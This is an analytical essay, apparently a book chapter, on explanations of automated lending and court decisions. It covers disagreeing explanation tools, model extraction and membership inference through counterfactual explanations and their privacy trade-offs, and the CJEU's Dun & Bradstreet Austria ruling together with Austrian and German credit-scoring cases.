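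Single cases like these show that explanations can conflict, but not how often. In the FinRegLab tests, even the better tools disagreed on about half of their reasons when explaining complex models, so a lender that tried two of them would often have two credible lists of reasons to choose from.

Bordt and colleagues argue that the choice of explanation matters because most people who ask for one are in a dispute. When engineers debug their own model, everyone wants the most revealing explanation, and several different ones may be useful. A bank that refuses a loan expects that the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to choose one that gives her nothing to contest. If the model is complicated, she cannot prove that the bank chose badly, because there is no single true reason to compare its explanation with. They conclude that explanations generated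 after the decision are unsuitable for the law's purposes, and that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion should require models that people can understand directly.

The conclusion is too sweeping for lending. Lenders and borrowers both want loans to be repaid, so their interests overlap, as they do in the model of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez. Some reasons, such as the bankruptcy in the earlier example, also come first on any sensible list. Applicants can test a counterfactual more easily than a list of reasons, because they can earn the extra $4,000 and apply again. But Bordt and colleagues are right that this test only shows whether the advice was true, not whether the bank picked it to suit itself. The applicant with two possible interest rates would find that the advice was true and still pay $900 too much.

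### When an explanation leads to fewer appeals

An explanation can also benefit a decision maker by discouraging complaints. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes research from University College Dublin's business school and Trinity College Dublin. According to the release, 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. They answered on seven-point scales.

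| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations worked mainly by making people feel that the process was fair. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that by explaining a decision, the court signals that it respects people's need to understand it.

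This is good news on the moral conception of autonomy, because a court that explains itself treats people with more respect than one that doesn't. The effect on intentions to appeal was also moderate, and the average stayed above 4, the middle of the scale, even with an explanation.

More worryingly, describing how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as the 0.93 points for explaining how it had reached its recommendation. A general description may give people a reason to trust the process, but they can't learn from it whether the court made a mistake in their own case, which they need to know to decide whether to appeal.

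Fewer appeals can mean that people have understood a sound ruling and accepted it, or that the explanation has pacified people who had good grounds to appeal. An average cannot distinguish these. Suppose that 20 out of 100 rulings are wrong and that 60 people would appeal without an explanation. Two different explanations could both bring the number down to 40:

| | Appeals against 80 sound rulings | Appeals against 20 wrong rulings | All appeals |
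|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| An explanation that helps people judge the ruling | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| An explanation that only reassures them | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The informative explanation halves the appeals against sound rulings and increases those against wrong ones. The reassuring explanation reduces both by a third, so 12 wrong rulings go unchallenged instead of 8. To tell which kind of explanation they had tested, researchers would need to include some wrong rulings and see whether people who received an explanation were more likely to spot the mistakes. The press release describes no such comparison. The participants also only imagined losing, and people facing a real penalty might read an explanation much more critically.

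Trust is easier to justify when people can check what they are told. Bordt and colleagues compare explanations with the advice of a human expert, whom we come to trust because we or another expert can test what she says, and because she will lose our trust if she is wrong. Someone who loses a court case or is refused a loan may deal with the court or lender only once and usually cannot test the explanation, so they may be unable to tell a correct explanation from one that is only persuasive.

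A lender saves money when it receives fewer complaints, whether or not the complaints would have been justified. It could send out several versions of its refusal letter and keep the one that produced the fewest complaints, without anyone asking why that version worked. A better test would use the same records to check whether borrowers whose files turned out to contain errors were more or less likely to dispute their refusal when they received the new letter.

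## What explanations reveal about the model and about other people

An applicant can judge an explanation better if she sees more of the model behind it. But each further explanation reveals something about the lender's formula, and some also reveal facts about other borrowers. Computer scientists usually study both as privacy problems, although only the second concerns people's privacy.

### How few explanations reveal a simple rule

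If the applicant knows that her lender's rule is linear, meaning that it adds up features with fixed weights, she can work out the whole rule from her two options ($54,000 with 3 years in her job, or $50,000 with 5). Both options score exactly the 60 points she needs, so the line between refusal and approval passes through both, which is enough to determine it.

With three features, the boundary is a flat plane, and three points determine it. In general, *n* independent points on the boundary determine a linear rule with *n* features. A point is independent if it doesn't follow from the others. The point at $52,000 with 4 years is not independent, because it follows from the applicant's two options. A lender whose linear rule has 100 features would reveal it in 100 explanations that each gave an independent point. Computer scientists call this model extraction, the reconstruction of a hidden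 model from its answers or explanations.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one explanation can be enough to reveal a linear model if the program finds the nearest approval by straight-line distance. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the direction of the recommended change reveals the ratio of the weights. Such a program would tell the applicant to earn $800 more and stay another 1.6 years. With income in thousands of dollars, those changes are 0.8 and 1.6, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2. Her new position then gives the threshold: 50.8 + 2 × 4.6 = 60.

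Programs that add up the separate changes usually recommend a single change, such as $4,000 more income. This reveals one point on the boundary but not its slope, and Otto and colleagues show that someone who can choose which profiles to submit needs *n* + 1 explanations to work out the formula. Short advice is easier to read and also reveals less about the formula. If the lender adds a safety margin, so that small changes in a person's circumstances don't undo the approval, working out the formula takes about twice as many queries.

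These proofs assume that the program always finds the exact nearest approval, and a real applicant has only one profile. But 100 refused borrowers with sufficiently different profiles could compare their letters and work out a linear rule with 100 features. The principal reasons in US credit notices are too vague for this, which protects the lender's formula but also makes the notices unhelpful to borrowers. A phrase like "length of employment", for example, gives no point on the boundary.

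### Copying complex models

The boundary of a complex model bends, so each point on it reveals only what happens nearby. For some complex models an exact copy is still possible. A decision tree, for example, sorts people by a series of questions about one feature at a time, such as whether their income is above $40,000. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover the whole tree in three steps:

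1. Submit a profile from the middle of the possible range and ask for the nearest profile that gets a different result.
2. Each feature that differs between the two reveals one of the tree's cut-offs. Divide the range at that point.
3. Repeat this in each part until a part contains no profile with a different result.

In the worst case, the results alternate between adjacent regions like the squares of a chessboard, and each region needs its own query. With ten cut-offs per feature, two features make 121 regions and five make 161,051. In tests on real data, the method needed far fewer queries than the only earlier method that recovers trees exactly. It also copied random forests, which combine many trees.

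The method requires a program that searches for the nearest approval within a chosen range. A refusal letter doesn't provide this, but GAM Coach, the online tool in which users set the range of values they would accept, comes much closer. A lender that tries to help people by letting them explore is therefore more exposed than one that only sends letters.

An attacker usually settles for an approximate copy of a neural network. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained networks on three real datasets and then attacked them. They submitted profiles, collected the network's decision and one counterfactual explanation for each, and trained a second network on both. The table shows the share of new cases in which the copy agreed with the original when the attacker did not know the original network's design.

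| Data | 100 profiles, with explanations | 1,000 profiles, with explanations | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | 89% | 95% | 81% (8,059 profiles) |
| Reoffending in Florida | 89% | 93% | 85% (1,192 profiles) |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 97% | 98% | 89% (4,948 profiles) |

A hundred explained decisions produced a better copy than thousands of unexplained ones. High agreement is easy to reach when a model gives most people the same answer, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the 98% figure. The attacker also had profiles from the same population as the original data. With randomly invented profiles, 1,000 explained decisions on the census data raised agreement to only about 85%.

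Copies of the model improved when the program returned several different counterfactuals for each profile. This supports the warning by Barocas and colleagues that offering people more routes to approval will eventually reveal the model. Giving slightly inexact advice also offers the lender little protection, since *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a method that works with counterfactuals that are only reasonably close to the decision boundary.

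Applicants may also want a copy of the lender's model. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that a reconstructed model would let people estimate their chances without formally submitting sensitive data, which is useful where applying can affect a credit score. Reconstruction may therefore give applicants more privacy, even though it exposes the lender's model.

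### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. A lender trains its model on the records of past borrowers, so the answer may show only that the person once borrowed there. But the answer would reveal a diagnosis if a hospital had trained the model on patients with one disease.

Explanations can help an attacker guess whether a person's record was in the training data, because training tends to push a model's boundary away from the records it learns from. A person who lies far from the boundary is therefore somewhat more likely to have been in the data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studied explanations that give a number for each feature's influence on the result. Among the most revealing were gradients, which measure how much the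 output would change if a feature changed slightly. These numbers tend to vary more from feature to feature near the boundary, so the attacker guesses that a person was in the data if that person's numbers vary little.

Shokri and colleagues also tested explanations that show people the training records that most influenced their result. These were much worse for privacy, because anyone who asks for an explanation sees real records. The researchers recovered almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Members of minorities were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to influence a model more.

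A counterfactual explanation directly gives the attacker an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) trained neural networks on data from 5,000 people from each of three data sets and allowed the attacker one explanation per person. The attacker trained imitation models on other people from the same population to learn what distances to expect for someone who was not in the training data.

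The main attack was set to misidentify only 1% of outsiders as people in the data. Random guessing at that rate would also find 1% of the people who were in the data. On American home-equity credit records, the attack found between 1.4% and 5.1% of them, depending on how the program generated its advice. On census incomes and hospital readmissions, it never found more than 1.6%.

Whether 5.1% is alarming depends on whom the attacker tests. Suppose he tests 2,000 people, half of whom were in the data. He flags about 51 of them correctly and 10 wrongly, so he is right about five times in six. If he tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the data, he still flags about 51 correctly but flags 990 wrongly. The attack is therefore a danger to people he already has good reason to think were in the data, but it is a poor way to search a whole population.

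Later results vary just as much. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who had no access to the model, only a collection of counterfactuals that other people had received and a small sample from the same population. They measured how often the attack ranked a person from the training data above someone outside it, which guessing would do half the time. The rate was 0.60 to 0.69 on COMPAS, a set of about 6,000 criminal records, but 0.49 to 0.53 on three larger sets, including the home-equity data. In November 2026, Hamdache reported in *XposedMIA* success rates of up to 0.95 from a single explanation per person. That is a best case, and many other results are close to chance, but a lender can no longer assume that giving each person one explanation is safe.

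It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from the explanations. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object that many researchers improve the attack and add explanations at the same time. One of the clearer comparisons is in *Explanations Leak* (2026), which used recordings of brain activity. According to the review, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference in that study from 58% to 77%.

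An explanation can also reveal private information about the person who received it if someone else sees it. Suppose the lender reports that the applicant's income lowered her score by 8 points relative to the average, and her years in the job lowered it by 4. Anyone who knows the scoring rule and the averages, $58,000 and five years, can work out that she earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers reconstructed people's private features from similar reports, using commercial services from Google and Microsoft, among others.

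### Advice made from other people's records

Some programs explain a refusal by showing the applicant the record of a real person whom the model approved. This makes the advice realistic, because someone has been in those circumstances. But suppose the record describes a warehouse manager of 38 in the applicant's postcode, with five years in his job, a salary of $50,000 and two late mortgage payments. An applicant who knows this neighbour's age and job can recognise him and learn his salary and that he fell behind on his mortgage.

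Privacy researchers call this a linkage attack. Someone matches facts she already knows about a person to a record, then learns the rest of what it contains. Otto and colleagues credit Goethals and colleagues (2023) with describing the problem for counterfactuals that use another person's data, and with proposing to anonymise the records, which makes the advice somewhat worse.

Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records were identical to each counterfactual. They compared two methods that draw on real records with two that calculate new profiles.

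| Data | Features | Matching records per counterfactual, methods using real records | Methods calculating new profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 8 | 3.0 and 3.5 | 0.001 or fewer |
| Census incomes | 9 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 |
| Home-equity credit | 23 | less than 0.001 and 0.8 | 0 |

More matches do not necessarily mean more danger, because a profile shared by three people partly hides each of them. The 0.8 on the home-equity data, however, suggests that a match there usually pointed to one person. The more features a record contains, the fewer people share it, so a lender that shows realistic examples from a detailed file is likely to expose someone.

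### What protection costs

**Grouping similar records.** The lender can replace one person's record with a range that covers several approved people. Requiring the range to cover at least *k* people is called *k*-anonymity. For example, the applicant might read that people with $48,000 to $52,000 and 4 to 6 years in their jobs got the loan. But the lender would refuse someone at the bottom of both ranges, who would score 48 + 8 = 56, the same as the applicant does now. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) found that even groups of two greatly reduced the share of valid explanations, though they usually protected sensitive facts better. Grouping also doesn't hide a fact that everyone in the group shares.

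**Synthetic examples.** A calculated profile need not match a real person, as the table shows, but it may describe a combination of features that hardly anyone has. A program can learn from real profiles to generate more realistic ones, but these may be too similar to the training data. The method behind the 5.1% result on home-equity records worked this way, so synthetic profiles can still pose a privacy risk.

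**Noise.** Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness, so that including or leaving out any one person's record can barely change the probability of any result. A number called ε sets how much is allowed. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that if the program generating the advice meets the strict form of this standard, no attacker's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of insiders and outsiders he identifies correctly, can exceed

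½ + (1 − e^−ε)/2

With ε = 0.1 the limit is 55%, close to guessing. With ε = 1 it is 82%, a much weaker guarantee. Stronger protection needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate and could move its boundary so that refused people have to make harder changes to be approved. New applicants would then bear part of the burden of protecting past borrowers.

Lighter measures can keep explanations more useful. *DeepLeak* (2026) tested trimming, masking and blurring explanations of image models. Oksuz and colleagues report that this cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. However, these measures lack the guarantee of differential privacy, and defences tend to stop only the attack they were designed for. In one experiment from the review, disguising a model's confidence scores did little to stop attacks that used the model's explanations.

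**Query limits.** A lender can restrict how many explanations each person gets. This slows down model extraction, but Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attacker can split queries between several accounts, and that a few hundred queries may look like normal use. Limits barely hinder membership inference from a single explanation, and they don't stop people from pooling explanation letters they already have. They mainly hurt honest applicants, who lose the chance to try out different plans.

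Protecting one person can also expose another. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that would let a loan applicant get advice by retrieving the nearest approved record from a lender's database without revealing her own features. But that record belongs to another applicant, and versions of the scheme differ in how well they protect the rest of the database.

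### Separating the firm's secret from the stranger's privacy

A lender may have good reasons to hide its formula, since a competitor could copy it or applicants could game it. Those reasons are commercial, and the lender should say so. The warehouse manager, by contrast, has a privacy claim, because the norms of lending don't allow the lender to tell a neighbour his salary as advice.

If the lender can produce an explanation from only its formula and the applicant's own file, the explanation doesn't show the applicant anyone else's record. "Earn $4,000 more" meets this test, so the lender can't withhold it to protect other people's records. The lender might reply that the formula itself contains traces of past borrowers' data, and that anyone who extracts the formula could search the copy for them. Oksuz and colleagues confirm that a copied model can serve as a starting point for attacks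 on people's data.

The risk of leaks is a good reason to test a model before explaining its decisions. It is a weaker reason to withhold explanations, because the lender chose how to build the model and could have built one that leaks less. Protecting customers' privacy and protecting the lender's formula also take different defences. Differential privacy in training protects past borrowers but still lets an attacker copy the formula, while query limits mainly protect the formula. A lender that cites its customers' privacy but has adopted only query limits is probably more worried about its formula.

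### Whether simple, published models avoid the conflict

If the lender published its two-feature rule, nobody would need to extract it, and no applicant would need to see another borrower's record. The lender would give up its secret and accept some risk that applicants would game the rule. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, has similarly published the points in its score.

Past borrowers would be fairly safe too if the lender had calculated the two weights from thousands of their records, because no single record would affect the weights much. Shokri and colleagues found that in artificial data with few features, the variation in an explanation was unrelated to which records were in the training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies overfitting as a main cause of successful membership inference. An overfitted model learns the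 peculiarities of individual records instead of general patterns, which a model with only two weights can barely do.

But a model that is simple in form can still leak. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested linear models on artificial data with 5,000 training records and between 100 and 7,000 features, and their simpler attack, which uses only the distance, worked better as the number of features grew. A short decision tree can also be risky. If one branch covers farmers over 70 with a past bankruptcy, and the lender has had only one such customer, his neighbours may be able to learn from the published tree whether he repaid.

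Oksuz and colleagues report that a simple summary of a complex model can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does, so publishing a summary is no safer by default. A lender needs to test for leaks before it publishes, because it can switch off an online tool that leaks but cannot take back a formula that people have already copied.

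## A refused phone contract in Austria and the limits of trade secrets

Companies that want to keep a formula secret have usually decided for themselves whether it deserves secrecy. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that they could no longer make that decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain automated profiling 'procedures'* (Newman, 2025) reports that nobody had previously asked EU judges how to resolve conflicts between people's right of access to their data and companies' claims to secrecy.

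### An explanation that contradicted the refusal

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The contract would have cost her €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that assesses people's credit for other businesses.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of its assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it didn't have to tell CK anything more. It had already told her a score and said that the calculation gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her.

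That phrase explains almost nothing, because the effect of equal weights depends on the units. A lender that adds income in thousands of dollars to years in a job gives the two equal weight, and so does one that measures income in tens of thousands. But a year in a job counts as much as $1,000 of income at the first lender and $10,000 at the second. CK couldn't tell which of her details had hurt her, or by how much.

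The score indicated that CK had very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. People rarely have reason to doubt a flattering explanation, but CK did because she had already been refused.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information, or at least by failing to justify withholding it. The decision became final, but it did not specify what D&B had to disclose, as Richard de la Tour (2024), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, points out. He was the Advocate General in the case, who advises the CJEU before it rules. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that D&B had done enough, even though D&B had sent CK nothing new. CK challenged the council before Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B would have to tell her. The expert listed:

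- the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the formula that produced the score;
- the value D&B had given her for each factor; and
- the ranges within which D&B treated different data alike (for example, whether it gave people of 30 and 34 the same value for age).

CK would also need to check that D&B had really used this formula. For this check, the expert wanted at least 25 comparable, non-anonymised cases from the same period that D&B had scored by the same rule. If the formula reproduced every score, it would very probably be the real one.

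The Vienna court could not simply order all this. Austria's Supreme Court treats scoring algorithms as trade secrets, and the comparison cases contained other people's data. Austrian data protection law also generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what EU law required.

### What a person must be able to understand

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the CJEU began by comparing translations of that phrase. The Dutch version refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the English and German words suggest information that is both understandable and worth having. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. The Czech version uses a word for procedure in place of "logic", and the Polish uses a word for principles. The Court relied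 on both, so CK can require D&B to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce her credit profile.

The Court held that the main purpose of this information is to let people use their rights to give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. Scholars had disagreed about this right since 2017, when Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR didn't contain it and Selbst and Powles argued that it did.

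A company cannot satisfy the right by sending a complex formula on its own, or by describing every computational step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept information about how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the Court gave it only as an example of what might be enough.

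If the applicant with 56 points had applied online in the EU, telling her "Had you earned $4,000 more, we would have approved the loan" would probably not have been enough by itself. The Court held that a person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and this explanation omits her years in the job, which also counted. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that she must understand "how they have been used". A similar omission would be worse for the man who lost 10 points for a bankruptcy, because he could not contest it if it belonged to somebody else.

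A letter would be much more likely to satisfy the Court if it named both features and told the applicant that either $4,000 more income or two more years would have changed the result. The one-line rule with a sentence of explanation would also be much more likely to satisfy the Court, since it objected only to complex formulas.

The ruling therefore excludes the barest partial explanations but leaves the company much choice. The Court did not settle how many changes a company must describe or who picks them. A lender whose model uses hundreds of features must still summarise them to be concise, and it can still tell an applicant how to get a loan at 18% without mentioning how to get one at 9%.

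CK's two results contradicted each other. The Court said that if D&B had prepared one profile for the phone operator and told her about another, she could demand to see the operator's version, and D&B would have to explain why the two differed.

### Who decides what stays secret

Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give the contested information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and can order the company to disclose all or part of the information. National law cannot determine the result in advance, so Austria could no longer exclude access as a rule.

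Previously, CK had to argue that information was not secret without having seen it. Now the company has to produce it, and an official bound by confidentiality can check whether it meets the legal definition of a trade secret. A list of the data used will probably often fall outside that definition, because it has little commercial value if competitors use much the same data. Exact weights are more likely to qualify as trade secrets.

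But the official may see the weights while CK does not. The Vienna court had itself warned that a person without the details may be unable to check the explanation or challenge the decision.

The problem is less serious for other people's data than for the formula. CK needed the 25 strangers' records only to confirm that D&B had described its method truthfully. An official can run that check and tell her the result, and the strangers keep their privacy. But she can't argue that D&B should not have marked her down for her address unless she knows that it did, and roughly by how much. She would not learn that from an official's assurance that the formula is genuine.

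The EU's trade secrets directive provides a possible compromise. When one company sues another over a stolen secret, the court may restrict access to the evidence, but it must let at least one person from each side and their lawyers see it. The CJEU quoted this rule but neither required nor prohibited a similar arrangement in cases like CK's, so a national court could presumably let a lawyer or expert acting for her read the formula in confidence.

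Advocate General Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be rare because, in his view, people have no right to technical information that takes expertise to understand, such as an algorithm, so most explanations will not reveal a trade secret. This is a sensible reason to keep explanatory letters short, but a weaker reason to withhold the formula from someone who asks for it. CK could have taken the formula to an adviser, and the Austrian court's own expert believed that she could understand her profile only with the formula and the values that went into it. The CJEU worded its ruling more cautiously. It held that a complex formula alone is not enough, which leaves some room to argue that a person may have the formula as well as an explanation.

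### Whether the explanation is true

The Advocate General went further than the CJEU in one respect, proposing that the information should let a person verify that the method and criteria led to the result. The CJEU left this requirement out of its answer and pointed instead to the ordinary right of access, which lets people check whether the data about them are correct.

That right would let someone discover a wrong date of birth, but not a false account of how D&B used a correct one. This matters in CK's case because the account she received apparently did not match the assessment that the phone operator used.

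The Court's defenders can reply that authorities can demand everything they need from a company. They can also rightly say that authorities are better equipped than a customer to test a model. But Vienna's city council had accepted D&B's explanation as sufficient, and it took an expert and a further court to question it. Official checks will protect people only if authorities carry them out without waiting for a customer to prove that something is wrong.

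### Whether explanation software can meet the standard

The words "actually applied" set a high standard for a company with a complex model. In the FinRegLab tests, even the better tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal, so a company using one could not be confident it had identified the principles its model applied.

The ruling strengthens Bordt and colleagues' case for models that people can understand directly, although the Court did not discuss any particular software. If complexity is no excuse, a company whose explanation tools contradict each other must still explain its decisions, and it may have to choose a model it can explain. The withdrawn CFPB circular took the same position in the United States.

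Counterfactual explanations fit the ruling better. A company can change one item in a person's file, run the model again and truthfully report the result. But since many true counterfactuals exist for one decision, a company could follow the Court's suggestion while deliberately choosing one that gives the customer little to contest. A few counterfactuals may also not convey the principles behind the whole assessment, because each reports only what a particular change would do.

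Counterfactual explanations also complicate the Advocate General's view of secrecy. Otto and colleagues proved that a single counterfactual can sometimes reveal a whole linear formula. If the scoring rule is simple, an explanation that anyone can understand may therefore reveal the trade secret. D&B might argue that the information the Court suggested is itself secret and must go to the authority first.

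Authorities should usually reject that argument. A letter that describes two or three single changes reveals little of a formula with dozens of features. The risk is mainly that people will pool their explanations, which is a poor reason to refuse to give one customer an explanation.

In 2026, Buijsman proposed that people should make the decisions and use opaque systems only for support. This would avoid the need to explain the software, but it could also weaken the customer's legal position. CK's right applies only to automated decisions, so a company that gave a person real responsibility for the decision might escape the duty that the CJEU defined. That person could explain the decision, but the customer might have no right under this article to demand an explanation.

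### How Austria applied the ruling

Austria's data protection authority reacted within two weeks, warning credit agencies in a circular of 11 March that a general description of their methods would probably not be enough (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The agencies had to explain the individual case and submit any alleged secrets to the authority, and they risked fines if they did not.

In May the Federal Administrative Court decided a dispute that began with a complaint in 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that the credit agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the man who complained. During the case it emerged that the agency had sent other companies scores that rated his credit as very good. The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but did not identify the secrets or hand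 them over despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected this claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The new procedure can clearly help people when a company won't cooperate, but it is less certain how much they will learn when a company submits a detailed file and a court agrees that most of it is secret.

A case about an energy contract gives a better idea of what an explanation has to contain. In October 2023, a man applied through an agent for electricity and gas. Within a minute, the supplier welcomed him as a customer and then rejected him because of his credit. It had automatically looked up his "RiskIndicator", a score from the credit agency KSV1870 on which higher numbers are worse. He says his score was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggests that it rejected everyone at 400 or above. If both figures are right, a score of 399 would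 have been low enough to pass the credit check.

KSV1870 sent him a list of the variables that could enter the score and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. In a decision of 25 September, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found this worthless, because no other kind of effect is possible. For some variables KSV1870 did give a direction, for example that payment problems lower a person's credit standing and owning property raises it, but everybody knows that already. The man could not tell whether the data were right, how much each item mattered or what would have changed the result.

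The authority ordered both companies to explain, within four weeks:

1. which specific data went into the score, and by what mathematical and statistical principles;
2. how much each item mattered and how it influenced the result; and
3. how the score could affect whether he got, kept or lost a contract.

An average person had to be able to understand all the information provided. US lenders have to provide considerably less, and need not even reveal whether a factor counted for or against the applicant. The decision was open to appeal.

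The authority accepted that the supplier needed automated decisions for its contracts. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. Even at 30 minutes each, checking 6,000 by hand would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. KSV1870, however, had no contract with the man and no consent from him, so the authority banned it from calculating scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he agreed.

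After the man protested, the supplier offered him a different tariff in January 2024, but by then he had signed a less favourable contract elsewhere. In February he threatened to sue KSV1870 over wrong or incomplete data, and it responded by reviewing his file by hand and giving him a better score. He had no useful explanation of the original score, so he could contest it only by guessing that something in his file was wrong.

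### Proving that there was a decision

CK and the energy customer both knew that a company had turned them down. People who don't know they were turned down may have no right to an explanation, according to a ruling of 11 June 2026 by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof.

The case concerned a man who had asked a credit agency for his data in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. Such companies may automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments if the score is poor. The data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain its scoring, and the Federal Administrative Court had upheld the order because the score was generally a decisive factor for the agency's clients and so could have affected him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment because the mere possibility that the score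 had affected him was not enough. The lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about the man, or what effect it had on him.

The ruling is a defensible reading of the GDPR, which limits the right to an explanation to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Under the CJEU's 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, a score counts as such a decision only if another company draws strongly on it. Without some limit, everyone in an agency's database could demand an explanation of every score. People still have the ordinary right to a copy of their data.

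But the credit agency has the score and the shop has the decision, while the customer may see neither. The required explanation also comes too late to help people plan. Vaassen's student, who wanted to know what a selection program valued before spending years on a degree, would have to apply and be rejected first.

German courts have disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. The OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025) puts it on the customer, partly because the agency cannot see how its clients decide either. The LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) instead presumes that a company that pays for scores relies on them unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption is fairer because an agency can ask a paying client how it uses the scores, or require an answer in its contract, and a customer can do neither. The CJEU may address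 the question, since Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report a further request for a ruling on automated credit scoring. For now, if an Austrian shop removes "pay by invoice" from its checkout page without telling the customer, he has very little evidence that it decided anything about him.

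## How Germany's SCHUFA score went from trade secret to published points

Austrian courts can now review a credit agency's claim to secrecy, but only after someone has complained. In Germany, the largest credit agency, SCHUFA, has published the points that make up its newest score. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, SCHUFA has files on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Companies regularly check those files before they open a current account or sign a phone contract. SCHUFA had long defended its older formulas as trade secrets, and it was still doing so in October 2026, seven months after it introduced the published score.

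### The formula that a court protected in 2014

SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing their data with those of statistical groups of people who had similar records in the past. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the data behind the older scores, including date of birth, sex, number of addresses, past defaults, the previous year's credit applications, the amount of credit in use and the length of credit history.

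People who asked for their result received a "base score", expressed as a percentage. In an example from conference slides by Blasek (2025), the base score is 99.62%, which means that about 9,962 out of 10,000 people in the same statistical group are expected to pay as agreed and about 38 are expected not to.

In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA did not have to reveal how it calculated such a number. According to Blasek, the ruling protected the formula, the general quantities that went into it, the weight of each element and the way SCHUFA formed its comparison groups. Under this rule, the applicant in the running example could have learned that her lender had recorded $50,000, 3 years in her job and a score of 56, but not that a year counted for as much as $2,000. She could have corrected a wrong figure without knowing whether the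 correction was worth the trouble.

Officials could still check the method. Blasek notes that German law required a scientifically recognised statistical procedure, that outside experts assessed SCHUFA's, and that the supervisory authority could see it. SCHUFA was therefore keeping the method from competitors and the people it scored.

Companies bought scores tailored to their own industry instead of using the base score. The person in Blasek's example scored 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for mail order. Someone who looked only at their base score could therefore misjudge how a particular company would rate them.

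### When calculating a score counts as a decision

*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how refused customers who wanted reasons were often sent back and forth between the bank and SCHUFA. The bank, which could not explain the score, referred them to SCHUFA. SCHUFA could explain it, but replied that it supplied only a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

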